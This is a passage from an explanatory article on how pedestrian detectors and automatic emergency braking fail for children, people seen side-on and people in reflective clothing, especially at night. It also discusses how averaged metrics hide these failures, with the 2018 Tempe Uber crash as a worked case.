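| Side-on to the car | Facing the car | 3.0 | 0.07 |
| Side-on to the car | Facing away | 6.3 | 0.15 |
| Hip, knee or ankle hidden | Same joint visible | 21.1 | 0.43 to 0.55 |
| Shoulder, elbow or wrist hidden | Same joint visible | 12.2 | 0.28 to 0.32 |
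| Eye, ear or nose hidden | Same point visible | 4.7 | 0.10 to 0.15 |

Posture has small effects, but the effect for people seen side-on is still worrying because they are often crossing the car's path. Restricting the test to people more than 110 pixels tall did not reverse any of the gaps.

Hidden legs matter far more. For the two YOLOv12 versions without extra training on pedestrians, a hidden knee or ankle raised the miss rate by more than 30 percentage points. The researchers examined each joint separately, but someone standing behind a parked car usually has both knees and ankles hidden, so the increase linked to a hidden ankle is not due to the ankle alone. The postures also overlap, because a walking person's legs look farther apart from the side than from the front.

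A bonnet 90 centimetres high hides an adult roughly to the hips but nearly all of a 1-metre child. So a detector that treated equally visible adults and children alike would still miss more children behind parked cars. Li and colleagues labelled only people with little or nothing in front of them, so their miss rates don't include this effect.

Better detectors generally had smaller gaps in miss rate. At a confidence threshold of 0.75, the miss rate for people with their legs together was higher than for people with their legs apart by 2.9 percentage points with Cascade RCNN and 15.7 points with the larger YOLOv12 model. Extra training on CityPersons reduced this gap for the smaller YOLOv12 model from 12.6 points to 6.8. But with the same training, the gap between people seen side-on and people facing away grew from 7.7 points to 11.5.

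### Could posture or clothing explain the gap between women and men?

Posture alone probably doesn't explain why detectors miss women more often than men at night. Khoshkdahan and colleagues did not separate their results by gender or time of day, but their figures allow a rough check. If having legs together raises the miss rate by 6.8 points, women would have to stand that way about 50 percentage points more often than men to produce the gap of 3.37 points. Even if darkness tripled the effect of posture, women would still have to stand that way about 17 percentage points more often.

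An explanation based on posture would also have to account for why the gap between men and women is almost zero by day. Their postures presumably don't change after dark, so detectors would have to rely more on the shape of the legs in poor light. That is possible, since low beams light the legs best.

Clothing is a more plausible cause, though no study has tested it. A long coat or skirt hides the gap between the legs. By day a detector can still use colour and texture, but at night a dark coat may appear as little more than a vague shape. If more women than men wore such clothes in the night-time images, detectors could miss women more often without using gender itself.

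Height could also contribute. Women are shorter than men on average, so they appear slightly smaller at the same distance. The difference may not matter by day, when the image is clear, but could at night, when more people are close to the limit of what the detector can find.

Researchers could test these explanations by labelling the night-time images for clothing, visible legs and height in pixels, then comparing women and men who match on all three. Until someone does this, the gap is a reason for further testing, not evidence that detectors respond to gender itself.

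### Emergency braking tests at night

An image benchmark evaluates only the boxes a detector draws. In a track test, a production car drives towards a moving dummy, and researchers record whether the car warns the driver, brakes and stops in time. The result depends on everything from the sensors to the brakes, including the confidence threshold the carmaker chose. It also shows how early the car reacts, which single images cannot. However, researchers can do only a few runs with one or two dummies, and they cannot tell from a collision which part of the system failed.

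The American Automobile Association (AAA), a motoring organisation, ran the same night test twice, six years apart. For *Performance of Pedestrian Automatic Emergency Braking Systems* (2025), researchers drove four cars with low-beam headlights at 40 km/h towards an adult dummy walking across an unlit road. The driver released the accelerator after a warning but never braked.

In 2019, earlier versions of the same four models hit the dummy at full speed in all 16 night runs. The newer cars avoided it in 12 of 20. The researchers also ran tests by day and tests with the dummy in a road worker's fluorescent shirt and trousers with reflective bands. The table shows how many of five runs ended without a collision.

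| Car | Day, ordinary clothes | Day, high-visibility clothes | Night, ordinary clothes | Night, high-visibility clothes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honda Accord (2024) | 5 | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| Toyota Camry (2025) | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Chevrolet Malibu (2025) | 5 | 5 | 1 | 3 |
| Tesla Model 3 (2025) | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| **All runs** | **18 of 20** | **19 of 20** | **12 of 20** | **13 of 20** |

By day, the Malibu warned the driver when the dummy was 17 to 20 metres away. At night, with the dummy in ordinary clothes, it gave no warning in one run and warned at only 9 to 15 metres in the other four. It braked in all four but hit the dummy in three, at speeds between 11 and 35 km/h. The system detected the dummy in these four runs, but usually too late to avoid a collision. The Camry warned at more than 20 metres in nearly every run, by day and by night, so a production car can avoid this delay.

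Poor detection probably contributed little to the Tesla's daytime collisions. With the dummy in ordinary clothes, the car warned the driver at 24 to 27 metres in every run but never applied the brakes automatically. It slowed only because its motor recovers energy when the driver releases the accelerator. This slowing was enough to avoid the dummy by 14 to 22 centimetres in three runs, but in the other two the car hit it at about 26 km/h.

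IIHS had found a similar contrast between day and night in its first night-time ratings. Of the 12 vehicles that earned only a basic rating or no credit at night, eight had earned one of the two highest ratings by day, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Few vehicles excel in new nighttime test of pedestrian autobrake*.

Since then, IIHS has made the night test a larger part of its ratings, and carmakers have improved their systems. IIHS (2026) announced in March that 45 models had earned its highest award, which now requires a "good" rating for pedestrian braking.

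### Reflective clothing

Clothes designed to make people visible to drivers can make some cars less likely to brake. In *A case study of nighttime pedestrian automatic emergency braking performance*, Kidd and Spivey (2024) tested three 2023 models at 40 km/h with an adult dummy in four outfits. One outfit was black with reflective strips on the limbs and joints, a pattern that helps human drivers recognise a walking person. They also varied the street lighting from none to 20 lux, the level that US federal guidance recommends for crossings.

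The Honda CR-V hit the dummy in 84% of runs, the Mazda CX-5 in 88% and the Subaru Forester in 2%. The Subaru stopped completely in every run but one. IIHS's *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025) gives the average reduction in speed before the car reached the dummy. These are the low-beam results for the other two cars:

| Car | Street lighting | Black clothes | Reflective jacket | Reflective strips | White clothes |
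|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honda CR-V | None | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Honda CR-V | 10 lux | 9% | 0% | 0% | 95% |
| Honda CR-V | 20 lux | 39% | 0% | 0% | 62% |
| Mazda CX-5 | None | 30% | 53% | 0% | 38% |
| Mazda CX-5 | 10 lux | 31% | 58% | 0% | 33% |
| Mazda CX-5 | 20 lux | 84% | 62% | 0% | 32% |

Neither car slowed when the dummy wore reflective strips, whatever the street lighting. The Honda also failed when the dummy wore a reflective jacket, but the jacket helped the Mazda on the darker roads. With the dummy in black on an unlit road, switching from low to high beams raised the Honda's average speed reduction from 0% to 40% and the Mazda's from 30% to 68%.

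The cause is still uncertain. Reflective material sends headlight beams straight back towards the car, so the strips may appear as overexposed shapes that do not resemble a person. Training data may also have included too few such outfits. Kidd and Spivey conclude that the sensors may be inadequate or the software not robust enough to handle changes in how people look at night.

The AAA results suggest that the problem affects more than one Honda model. At night, the Accord avoided the dummy in two of five runs when it wore ordinary clothes and in none of five when it wore high-visibility clothes. That difference is small enough to be chance, but the Accord also gave no warning in any of the high-visibility runs. In a separate test, the CR-V similarly failed to slow for reflective clothing. The Toyota, Tesla and Subaru results show that other systems can handle such clothing.

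A car can earn a good safety rating and still fail to brake for pedestrians in reflective clothing, because IIHS dresses the dummies in its standard test in black shirts and blue trousers. The Accord earned a 2026 IIHS award that requires at least an "acceptable" rating for pedestrian braking, but that rating does not show whether the car now brakes for people in reflective clothing.

### Child dummies

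In track tests, cars have often hit child dummies more frequently than adult ones, but the tests do not compare the two under equal conditions. AAA's *Automatic Emergency Braking with Pedestrian Detection* (2019) reported that cars travelling at 32 km/h by day hit a child dummy in 89% of runs and an adult dummy in 60%. At 48 km/h, every car hit the child dummy in every run. The child dummy ran out from between two parked cars, while the adult dummy crossed in the open, so the cars had less time to detect the child dummy, whatever its size.

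The IIHS test has a similar limitation. Its child dummy also runs out from behind parked vehicles, but in daylight, while its adult dummy appears in the dark. Running both dummies from the same place in the same light would show how much a child's size affects braking.

In October, IIHS (2026) published its first ratings for cargo vans and heavy pickup trucks. Of the 11 models tested, two earned a "good" rating for pedestrian braking and three an "acceptable" one. Several, including two of those rated acceptable, had more trouble with the child in the daytime test than with the adult in the nighttime test. In some runs, the system detected the child at a distance but stopped detecting the child as the vehicle came closer.

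IIHS suggests that the vehicles' tall front ends may be the cause, because the sensors sit near the rear-view mirror and must look over the bonnet. Suppose a camera is 2 metres above the ground and 1.8 metres behind the bonnet's front edge, which is 1.4 metres high. The bonnet hides the lower half of a 1-metre-tall child standing 2.7 metres in front of the vehicle, and the whole child at 1.2 metres. At 1.2 metres, the camera can still see the top 75 centimetres of a 1.75-metre-tall adult.

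A tall bonnet can block a camera's view of a child, and it blocks more as the vehicle approaches. Public driving datasets might not reveal this problem, because many of their cameras are on ordinary cars with lower bonnets. A detector that performs well on those images could still miss a child when installed in a tall pickup.

### Motorcycles and bicycles

The vans and pickups did even worse with motorcycles. IIHS tests motorcycles as part of its rating of how well vehicles brake for other vehicles, which also uses a passenger-car target and checks for warnings about a lorry trailer. The motorcycle was the hardest target, and several systems neither warned the driver nor slowed in most motorcycle runs.

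Passenger cars do better in the same test, at 50, 60 and 70 km/h. More than 77% of the 2026 models that IIHS had tested by March earned an acceptable or good rating. This rating combines results for all targets, so it does not show how often cars fail to brake for a motorcycle.

AAA's latest tests also focused on other vehicles. Automotive Fleet's *AAA Testing Finds Gaps in Intersection AEB Crash Prevention* (2026) reports that four 2026 models avoided collisions in standard tests at junctions, but three of them failed when another vehicle turned into their path. Neither of the IIHS tests uses a bicycle target, so a car can earn the highest rating in both without having to brake for a cyclist.

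## How can an average score hide failures on one group?

An average can hide failures on a group that carries little weight in it. For example, a miss rate for all pedestrians depends almost entirely on adults, because most pedestrians are adults. A benchmark that scores several kinds of people as one class gives no separate figure for any of them. A mean over classes can rise even when a detector gets worse at detecting cyclists, if it improves enough at detecting barriers. Scoring each group separately solves much of the problem, but only for groups that annotators have labelled.

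### Pooling everyone into one miss rate

A pooled miss rate weights each group by its size. With n_a adults and n_c children, whose miss rates are m_a and m_c:

pooled miss rate = (n_a m_a + n_c m_c) / (n_a + n_c)

Li and colleagues compared 19,524 adults with 591 children, so children have only 3% of the weight in the average. Faster RCNN missed 5.24% of the adults and 26.06% of the children. The table shows its miss rate for both groups combined, and what that rate would be if it had found every child or missed every child.

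| Children missed | Miss rate for children | Pooled miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 5.1% |
| 154 (the real result) | 26.06% | 5.85% |
| All 591 | 100% | 8.0% |

Someone who saw only the pooled miss rate would think a version of Faster RCNN that missed every child was a good detector. Its 8.0% would still be the second lowest of the eight detectors in the study, well below YOLOX's 13.5%.

Pooled miss rates can also rank detectors wrongly for children. ALFNet has a lower pooled miss rate than CSP (37.1% against 38.1%), but it missed more children (316 against 298). In this sample, a one-point drop in the adult miss rate more than offsets a 33-point rise in the children's miss rate. If an update to Faster RCNN detected another 1% of the adults but missed twice as many children, its pooled miss rate would fall.

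The pooled rate also depends on who was on the street. If a tenth of the pedestrians were children, as might be true near a school, Faster RCNN's pooled rate would be 7.3% with the same miss rate for each group. A company's overall crash rate is a similar average, since it combines collisions with cars, cyclists and pedestrians.

### Scoring several kinds of people as one class

The nuScenes benchmark scores adults, children, construction workers and police officers as a single class, "pedestrian", although the dataset labels them separately. According to *data card nuScenes*, a summary of the dataset's labels, there are 208,240 boxes around adults, 9,161 around construction workers, 2,066 around children and 727 around police officers. Adults make up 95% of that class and children 0.9%, so a detector could find 99% of the pedestrians without finding one child.

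The 2,066 boxes could come from only about 50 children. Annotators drew a new box around each person twice a second in 20-second scenes, so one child can account for 40 boxes.

The benchmark leaves out strollers (1,072 boxes), wheelchair users (503) and people on small devices such as skateboards and scooters (395), so a detector's score doesn't fall when it misses them. If the detector puts a "pedestrian" box on a wheelchair user, the box will normally count as a false positive, because the benchmark has no pedestrian there to match.

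Researchers also apply these categories to other datasets. *DrivIng* (Rößle, Xie and colleagues, 2026) presents recordings of an 18-kilometre route by day, at dusk and at night. Annotators labelled e-scooter riders as one class and people using wheelchairs or electric mobility aids as another. To test detectors under the nuScenes rules, the researchers then merged e-scooter riders with cyclists and wheelchair users with adult pedestrians.

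CenterPoint, the lidar detector, scored 88.1 by day on the merged "bicycle" class. The full dataset has 299 tracks of cyclists and 25 of e-scooter riders, so the score mostly reflects how well CenterPoint detects cyclists. The dataset also has 758 tracks of ordinary pedestrians and five of people with wheelchairs or mobility aids, and none of those five was recorded at night. Five tracks are too few for a useful separate score, but the merged pedestrian score is no more informative about wheelchair users.

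Merging classes is often reasonable for the detector. A car that labels a child "pedestrian" has found the child, and it may not need a finer label to brake. But if the evaluation also drops the finer labels, the average score can hide failures on children. Researchers can keep one output class and still count how many annotated children the detector marks with a "pedestrian" box.

### Averaging over classes

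Mean average precision (mAP) avoids part of the pooling problem by giving every class the same weight. Bicycles make up 1% of the boxes in nuScenes but a tenth of its mAP. But equal weights don't reflect who gets hurt. Barriers and traffic cones together make up a fifth of mAP, twice as much as pedestrians.

The numbers in this table are invented. They show an update to a detector on a benchmark with five classes:

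| Class | AP before | AP after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 88 | 88 | 0 |
| Truck | 60 | 68 | +8 |
| Barrier | 70 | 78 | +8 |
| Pedestrian | 85 | 82 | −3 |
| Cyclist | 60 | 50 | −10 |
| **mAP** | **72.6** | **73.2** | **+0.6** |

The update raises mAP, so a developer who tracked only that number would adopt it, and cyclists would be worse off.

*Long-Tailed 3D Detection via Multi-Modal Late-Fusion* (Ma, Peri and colleagues, 2023) reports a milder, real case. On the ten standard nuScenes classes, the detector CMT has a slightly higher mAP than DeepInteraction (70.3 to 69.9). But CMT scores lower on pedestrians (88.1 to 88.9), bicycles (66.7 to 67.8) and motorcycles (76.2 to 79.0). Its biggest advantage is on construction vehicles (36.9 to 30.1). The differences in mAP and in the pedestrian and bicycle scores are small enough to be noise.

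The nuScenes detection score gives each class's AP even less weight than mAP does. Caesar and colleagues built it half from mAP and half from five measures of how accurately the detector describes an object, including its size, direction and speed. A 10-point fall in bicycle AP lowers mAP by 1 point, which in turn lowers the detection score by half a point. The other five measures cover only objects that the detector matched, so missing a cyclist does not worsen them.

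### Scoring children as a class of their own

In *Towards Long-Tailed 3D Detection*, Peri, Dave and colleagues (2022) undid most of the merging. They scored detectors on 18 nuScenes classes, including children, strollers and police officers, but still left out wheelchair users. In long-tailed data, a few classes have most of the examples and many classes have very few.

CenterPoint scores 87.7 for pedestrians on the standard benchmark. When the researchers retrained it on all 18 classes, which separate adults from children, it scored 81.2 for adults and 0.1 for children.

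Ma and colleagues extended this work and have since added newer detectors to the comparison. The best general-purpose design, CCF from 2026, combines lidar and cameras. It averages 47.1 over all 18 classes, but scores 79.8 on common classes (more than 50,000 boxes each) and 9.2 on rare classes (fewer than 5,000).

Their own method does much better on rare classes. This table compares it with CenterPoint and CMT on the classes that consist of people or things people ride in or on:

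| Class | Boxes in nuScenes | CenterPoint (lidar) | CMT (lidar and camera) | Ma and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 208,240 | 81.2 | 87.7 | 89.2 |
| Construction worker | 9,161 | 14.2 | 34.4 | 63.9 |
| Child | 2,066 | 0.1 | 4.7 | 32.1 |
| Stroller | 1,072 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 45.4 |
| Police officer | 727 | 1.3 | 7.3 | 16.1 |
| Small mobility device | 395 | 0.1 | 4.1 | 42.3 |

Rarity alone can't explain the low scores. In the last column, mobility devices score higher than children even though they have a fifth as many boxes. Police officers and children have the lowest scores, and they are the classes that look most like ordinary adults. That fits Ma and colleagues' finding that detectors most often confuse a rare class with the most common class of the same general kind.

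#### Combining two separately trained detectors

Most systems that combine lidar and cameras use one network trained on matched data from both sensors. Ma and colleagues instead train separate lidar and camera detectors and combine only their outputs, which they call late fusion. A distant stroller may appear in lidar as only a handful of points, too few for even a person to identify, so a camera detector is better at identifying it. A camera detector also needs only two-dimensional boxes for training, which are easy to draw, so it can learn from much larger collections of images.

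Their program projects each lidar box onto the camera image and looks for a camera box that overlaps it. If there is none, it keeps the lidar box but lowers its confidence. It discards camera boxes that have no lidar partner. If the two detectors disagree about the class, the program takes the camera's label and the lidar's position. If they agree, it combines their confidence in class c:

p(c | camera, lidar) ∝ p(c | camera) × p(c | lidar) / p(c)

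p(c) is how common the class is. Each detector's confidence already reflects that, so dividing by p(c) avoids counting it twice. The formula assumes that, for a given class, the two sensors make independent errors, which is only roughly true because an obstruction can affect both.

CenterPoint's average for rare classes rose from 3.5 to 4.3 after the researchers trained it to predict broad categories as well as specific ones. Adding the camera detector raised the average to 16.9, and training that detector on more images raised it to 23.5. The average reached 29.2 after the researchers adjusted how the two sets of confidence scores combine.

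Children remain difficult, and their score of 32.1 is itself an average over distance. It is 37.0 within 30 metres and 1.5 beyond that, while adults score 90.2 and 63.9 over the same ranges. Ma and colleagues suggest that a small child nearby looks like a tall adult far away. That is a problem for a camera, but lidar measures the distance and therefore the person's real height. Their rule for settling disagreements takes the camera's label without checking it against that height, so adding the check may be an easy improvement.

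An average over the rare classes also hides differences. DeepInteraction averages 7.9 on these classes, including 30.9 for strollers and 0.0 for police officers.

### Does a score of 0.1 mean the detector cannot see children?

CenterPoint's child AP of 0.1 is alarming. To score, the detector had to put a box on the child and label the box "child". A child it boxed as an adult counts as a miss, so the AP does not mean that CenterPoint failed to detect 99.9% of the children.

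Both papers argue that calling a child an adult is a much less serious mistake than missing the child altogether, and they propose a hierarchical score that gives partial credit for such confusions. It works in three steps, shown here for the class "child":

1. In the ordinary score, a "child" box is correct if it lands on a child and a false positive if it lands anywhere else.
2. At the next level, evaluators ignore "child" boxes that land on a related class, such as an adult. These boxes count neither for nor against the detector.
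3. At the loosest level, they ignore "child" boxes that land on any other annotated object, such as a car.

This calculation gives less credit than its purpose suggests, because the partial credit for labelling a child "adult" goes to the adult class. The box stops counting as a false positive in the adult score, but the child score does not change because it includes only boxes labelled "child".

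CenterPoint's score for children is 0.1 at all three levels. Ignoring the boxes that labelled adults as children made no difference, so those errors were not its main problem. Either it hardly ever labelled a child as "child", or its correct boxes were far outnumbered by false positives on the background. The hierarchical score does not measure how many children it labelled as "adult".

The way nuScenes calculates AP can also push a weak score towards zero. Caesar and colleagues remove the parts of the curve where precision or recall is below 10%, because results there are noisy. Suppose a detector puts "child" boxes on 40 of 100 children but also puts 460 elsewhere. Its precision is 8%, and if no higher confidence threshold improves on that, its AP is 0 even though it labelled 40 children correctly. If the long-tailed benchmark keeps this rule, as seems likely, a score of 0.1 could hide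 a fair number of correct boxes.

The late-fusion results suggest that the lidar detector had placed boxes on many of the children. The program can only relabel existing lidar boxes or change their confidence, and this raised the AP from 0.1 to 32.1. An AP of 32.1 requires finding at least about a third of the children, so the lidar detector must already have had boxes on them or on someone very close to them. Some of those boxes may have had confidence too low for a real car to act on.

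Ma and colleagues also replaced the camera detector's output with the annotators' boxes to see how well the method would work with perfect camera detections. The average for rare classes rose to 73.6. The lidar detector had evidently located most of these objects, and the main difficulty was classifying them.

Ma and colleagues report that CenterPoint put a box with a pedestrian label of any kind on 95.5% of all annotated pedestrians. Nobody has published the same figure for children alone. Because children are less than 1% of the total, CenterPoint could reach 95.5% while missing all of them.

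It is also unclear how much the wrong label would matter on the road, because Peri and colleagues did not test how their scores affect a car's driving. They note that a stroller usually has an adult pushing it, so detecting the adult might be enough, but that would not help if the stroller were unattended.

### The same problem in medical imaging

Medical researchers have studied this problem under the name hidden stratification. In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) use the term for data that contain unrecognised subsets of cases, on which a model may do much worse than its overall score suggests.

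One of their examples is a model that looks for hip fractures in X-rays. It found 98.1% of 643 fractures, but only 91.1% of the 81 in the neck of the thigh bone and 90.0% of the 38 that were subtle. By these percentages, it missed about 12 fractures in all, about seven of them in the neck of the thigh bone.

Their most worrying example concerns pneumothorax, a collapsed lung. The model's area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that it scores a randomly chosen sick patient higher than a randomly chosen healthy one, was 0.87 overall. It was 0.94 for patients with a chest drain and 0.77 for those without. A chest drain is the usual treatment, so the model did worse on untreated patients, who were still in danger. Because 80% of the cases in the test set had a drain, the overall score mostly reflected the patients who least needed a diagnosis.

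Most people in pedestrian datasets are easy to detect, such as adults in full view. A detector that handles them well can get a high average score even if it misses the people a driver would worry about most, such as a child half-hidden by a parked car, because the test includes few or none of them.

### Finding groups that nobody has labelled

Disaggregated evaluation reports a score separately for each group or condition, so it requires labels. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues describe three ways to find the groups that matter.

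**Fuller labelling** starts from a list of subsets that experts consider important. For example, Li and colleagues labelled pedestrians as children or adults. This gives exact figures for the listed subsets, but it is slow and misses any subset that nobody thought to list.

**Auditing errors** means looking through a model's mistakes for patterns. Researchers discovered the pneumothorax model's problem this way, when a radiologist reviewed cases it had missed and noticed that many had no chest drain. An auditor could review missed pedestrians in the same way, but might not notice a pattern that occurs only a few times.

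**Automatic discovery** uses software to cluster test cases that the model represents similarly, then checks whether any cluster has an unusually high error rate. This worked well for pneumothorax, where patients with drains made up 84% of the cluster with few errors and 17% of the cluster with many. It failed on a set of bone and joint X-rays. For instance, X-rays showing metal implants made up 26% of one cluster and 29% of the other, although the model's performance on them clearly differed from its average.

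*Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) gives a likely reason for such failures. During training, a network learns to ignore details irrelevant to its task, such as differences in how a machine recorded the image. The clustering uses the network's internal representation of each image, which may no longer contain those details even if they still cause errors.

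Reflective clothing shows how this could affect driving. Kidd and Spivey found that two production cars did not slow at all for a dummy wearing reflective strips. Driving datasets rarely record what pedestrians are wearing, so a researcher could split the results by age, sex and time of day and still miss this failure. Kidd and Spivey found it in a track test because they had chosen the outfits deliberately.

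Splitting the data more finely also leaves fewer examples in each group. Ten labels with two values each, such as child or adult and day or night, produce 1,024 combinations. The night-time EuroCity Persons images that Li and colleagues labelled had only 68 children, even before further splitting. Researchers have to decide which combinations matter enough to collect more data on.

### Judging a model by its worst group

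Worst-group accuracy uses the lowest group score as the model's result. The equivalent for miss rates uses the highest group rate, so Faster RCNN's result would be 26.06% instead of 5.85%, and an improvement for adults would not change it.

Developers can also train for this target. Ordinary training reduces the average error over all examples, so common groups have the most influence. GroupDRO, which *Beyond Metadata* (2026) describes as the standard method, instead reduces the average error of whichever group is currently doing worst:

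minimise, over the model's settings, the largest value of (average error in group g) over all groups g

Wilson and colleagues multiplied their detector's errors on darker-skinned people by a fixed number. This is simpler than GroupDRO, which changes each group's weight during training as one group or another falls behind.

The method needs to know which group each training example belongs to. Some alternatives need fewer group labels. One trains a model, finds the examples it got wrong and trains again with more weight on those. Another retrains only the last layer of the network and leaves most of it unchanged. *Beyond Metadata* argues that all of these still assume some way of identifying the relevant groups, which developers often lack.

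A worst-group score also has weaknesses. It depends on the list of groups, so leaving wheelchair users off the list can make a detector look better. The worst group is often a small one whose score is uncertain. Some conditions are also hard for any detector. If the worst group is people in heavy fog, training to raise its score may make the detector much worse on other groups, for a small gain that a different sensor would provide more easily.

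### The case for a single score

An average gives researchers one number by which to compare detectors. Caesar and colleagues wanted such a number, and rejected an existing benchmark's use of separate thresholds for each kind of error, 30 in all, as "complex, arbitrary and unintuitive". With 18 scores per detector, almost every new design would be best on at least one, and its developers could choose which result to advertise.

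An average is also less noisy. The margin of error for Faster RCNN is about 0.3 percentage points on its pooled miss rate and about 3.5 points on its miss rate for children. Engineers may compare hundreds of versions of a detector during development. If they chose the version with the lowest miss rate for children, they might often pick one that scored well by chance.

Finally, an average might be a good enough guide to performance on small groups. Peri and colleagues observed in 2022 that lidar detectors which did well on common classes tended to do well on rare ones too. The larger comparison by Ma and colleagues does not support this. These are the six lidar-only detectors they tested:

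| Detector | Common classes | Rare classes |
|---|---|---|
| FSHNet | 79.2 | 3.3 |
| CenterPoint | 76.4 | 3.5 |
| CMT-L | 73.4 | 1.1 |
| BEVFusion-L | 72.5 | 10.6 |
| TransFusion-L | 68.5 | 8.4 |
| PointPillars | 64.2 | 3.4 |

BEVFusion-L and TransFusion-L have the highest scores on rare classes, although three of the other four detectors score higher than both on common ones. Someone who chose a detector by the first column would have picked FSHNet, whose score on rare classes is less than a third of BEVFusion-L's. Six detectors are too few to establish a general rule.

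Comparing systems does require a fixed formula, but the formula need not give a barrier the same weight as a pedestrian. The choice of weights is a judgement about what matters, even if nobody intended it as one. Noise is a poor reason to leave out the children's score, because pooling children with adults gives a steadier number only by making it mostly a measure of performance on adults. A better response to noise is to add more examples of children to the test set and publish margins of error.

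Developers can get most of the benefits of both approaches by ranking detectors on the average and limiting how far any one group's score may fall. In the invented example above, a limit of 5 points would have blocked the update even though mAP rose, because the score for cyclists fell by 10 points.

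## When does a missed detection put someone in danger?

A missed detection puts someone in danger when it leaves the car too little room to stop or steer clear. One missed frame rarely does that, because the system processes another a fraction of a second later, but a lasting miss, a late first detection or a wrong label can. Standard scores such as average precision don't measure how dangerous an error is, so researchers have designed metrics that give dangerous errors more weight. *Check Your Blind Spots* (Pham, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested a camera detector on road users the car had to brake for. The detector missed about half of the pedestrians and cyclists but no more than 11% of the vehicles. A car that detects two people equally well can still give way to only one of them.

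### Why one missed frame rarely matters

At 50 km/h, a car travels about 14 metres per second. A system that processes ten frames a second has ten chances to detect a pedestrian over that distance. If each frame were an independent test with miss rate m, the chance of missing someone in all ten would be m¹⁰. With the average miss rates from Li and colleagues, that would be roughly 1 in 4,000 for a child (m = 0.44) and 1 in 2 million for an adult (m = 0.24).

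But frames are not independent. A child in a dark coat beside a parked van looks much the same a tenth of a second later, so a detector that misses the child once will probably do so again. If all ten frames were identical, the chance of missing the child for the whole second would still be 44%. The actual chance is somewhere between this and the figure for independent frames, but tests on single images cannot establish where. They also cannot establish how much more often the detector misses children than adults for the whole second. The children's rate would be 1.85 times the adults' if the frames were identical, and more than 400 times if they were independent.

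Other parts of the system can make up for a missed detection. The tracker maintains an established track through short gaps in detection. Lidar or radar may pick up a person whom the camera detector misses. A cautious planner also slows down near a crossing or a row of parked vans, whether or not the system has detected a pedestrian.

Many errors involve objects that do not affect the driving. Pham and colleagues gave a simple braking controller detections from low-resolution images, then from images with about nine times as many pixels. With the same method of estimating distance, the controller chose the same action at both resolutions in 91% to 97% of frames, depending on the dataset. Most frames required no braking.

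### From a late detection to a collision

Intermittent misses can do harm by delaying a person's track. Sun and colleagues' simple tracker adds up a person's confidence scores and subtracts 0.3 for each missed frame. Suppose it reports a track once the total reaches 1.5. Someone detected at 0.9 in every frame is reported in the second frame, but someone detected at 0.5 in every other frame is reported only in the eleventh. At ten frames a second, the planner receives the second person's track 0.9 seconds later, even though the detector found both people in the first frame.

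The cost of such a delay depends on the car's stopping distance:

d = vt + v² / (2a)

Here v is the car's speed, t the time between detection and braking, and a the deceleration. At 50 km/h (13.9 m/s), with half a second before the brakes act and a firm deceleration of 7 m/s², the car needs 6.9 + 13.8 = 20.7 metres. If it detects a pedestrian at exactly that distance, it stops just in time. If it detects the same pedestrian half a second later, it starts braking 6.9 metres too late, and its speed at impact is:

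√(2 × 7 × 6.94) = 9.86 m/s, or about 35 km/h

Gamerdinger, Teufel and colleagues (2025), in *EPSM*, use a statistical model of real pedestrian accidents that turns impact speed into a risk of injury. With V as the speed in km/h and A as the pedestrian's age:

risk of death or serious injury = e^z / (1 + e^z), where z = −2.9893 + 0.0013V² + 0.0286A

A second formula of the same kind gives the risk of death. For a 40-year-old, the two formulas give these results:

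| Detection later by | Speed at impact | Death or serious injury | Death |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | No impact | – | – |
| 0.25 s | 25 km/h | 26% | 0.5% |
| 0.5 s | 35 km/h | 45% | 1% |
| 0.75 s | 43 km/h | 65% | 2% |
| 1 s | 50 km/h | 80% | 5% |

With a one-second delay, the car reaches the pedestrian before it starts to brake. The lower figures are less reliable, because the formula gives a 40-year-old a 14% risk of serious injury even at a speed of zero.

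A missed detection does far less harm to someone inside a car than to someone on foot. When an 1,800-kilogram car hits a 70-kilogram person at 35 km/h, the car slows by about 1 km/h, while the person's speed changes by almost the full 35 km/h. If the car instead hits a stationary car of equal weight, each car's speed changes by about half as much as the person's. Crumple zones, seat belts and airbags also spread the occupants' change in speed over a longer time, which reduces the force on them.

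### The collision in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test vehicle, a Volvo SUV fitted with the company's own automated driving system, killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that the system had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, when the SUV was about 110 metres away.

The system never labelled her as a pedestrian. NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* lists the labels it gave her and the paths it predicted:

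| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Not moving |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Not moving |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and other, changing several times | Not moving, or along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Not moving |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Not moving, partly in the SUV's way |
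| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the SUV's lane |

The software predicted an object's path from its label and its earlier positions, but it discarded those positions whenever the label changed. A few positions are enough to show that someone is walking across the road. The woman's label kept changing, so the system kept losing her earlier positions and treated her as stationary or as traffic in the next lane.

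A correct label might not have solved the problem immediately. Uber's software assigned no likely destination to pedestrians away from a crossing, so it could predict that one would cross the road only from the movement it had tracked while consistently labelling them as a pedestrian.

The SUV had plenty of room to stop when it first detected her. At 72 km/h, it needed about 42 metres, even with Uber's limits on how hard it could brake and how quickly the braking could build up. She was about 22 metres away when the system recognised the emergency, 1.2 seconds before impact.

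The software then delayed braking for one second. Uber had added this delay because it worried that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres. By the end of that second, the system could no longer avoid the collision within its braking limits, and it was designed not to brake hard just to soften an impact. It sounded an alert and planned a gentle slowdown. The SUV hit her at 63 km/h.

According to the NTSB, the SUV could have decelerated at an average of 0.92 g on that road, or about 9 m/s². If it had braked that hard 1.2 seconds before impact, it would have needed about 20 of the 22 metres left to stop. If the brakes had taken a fifth of a second to act, it would still have hit her at about 23 km/h.

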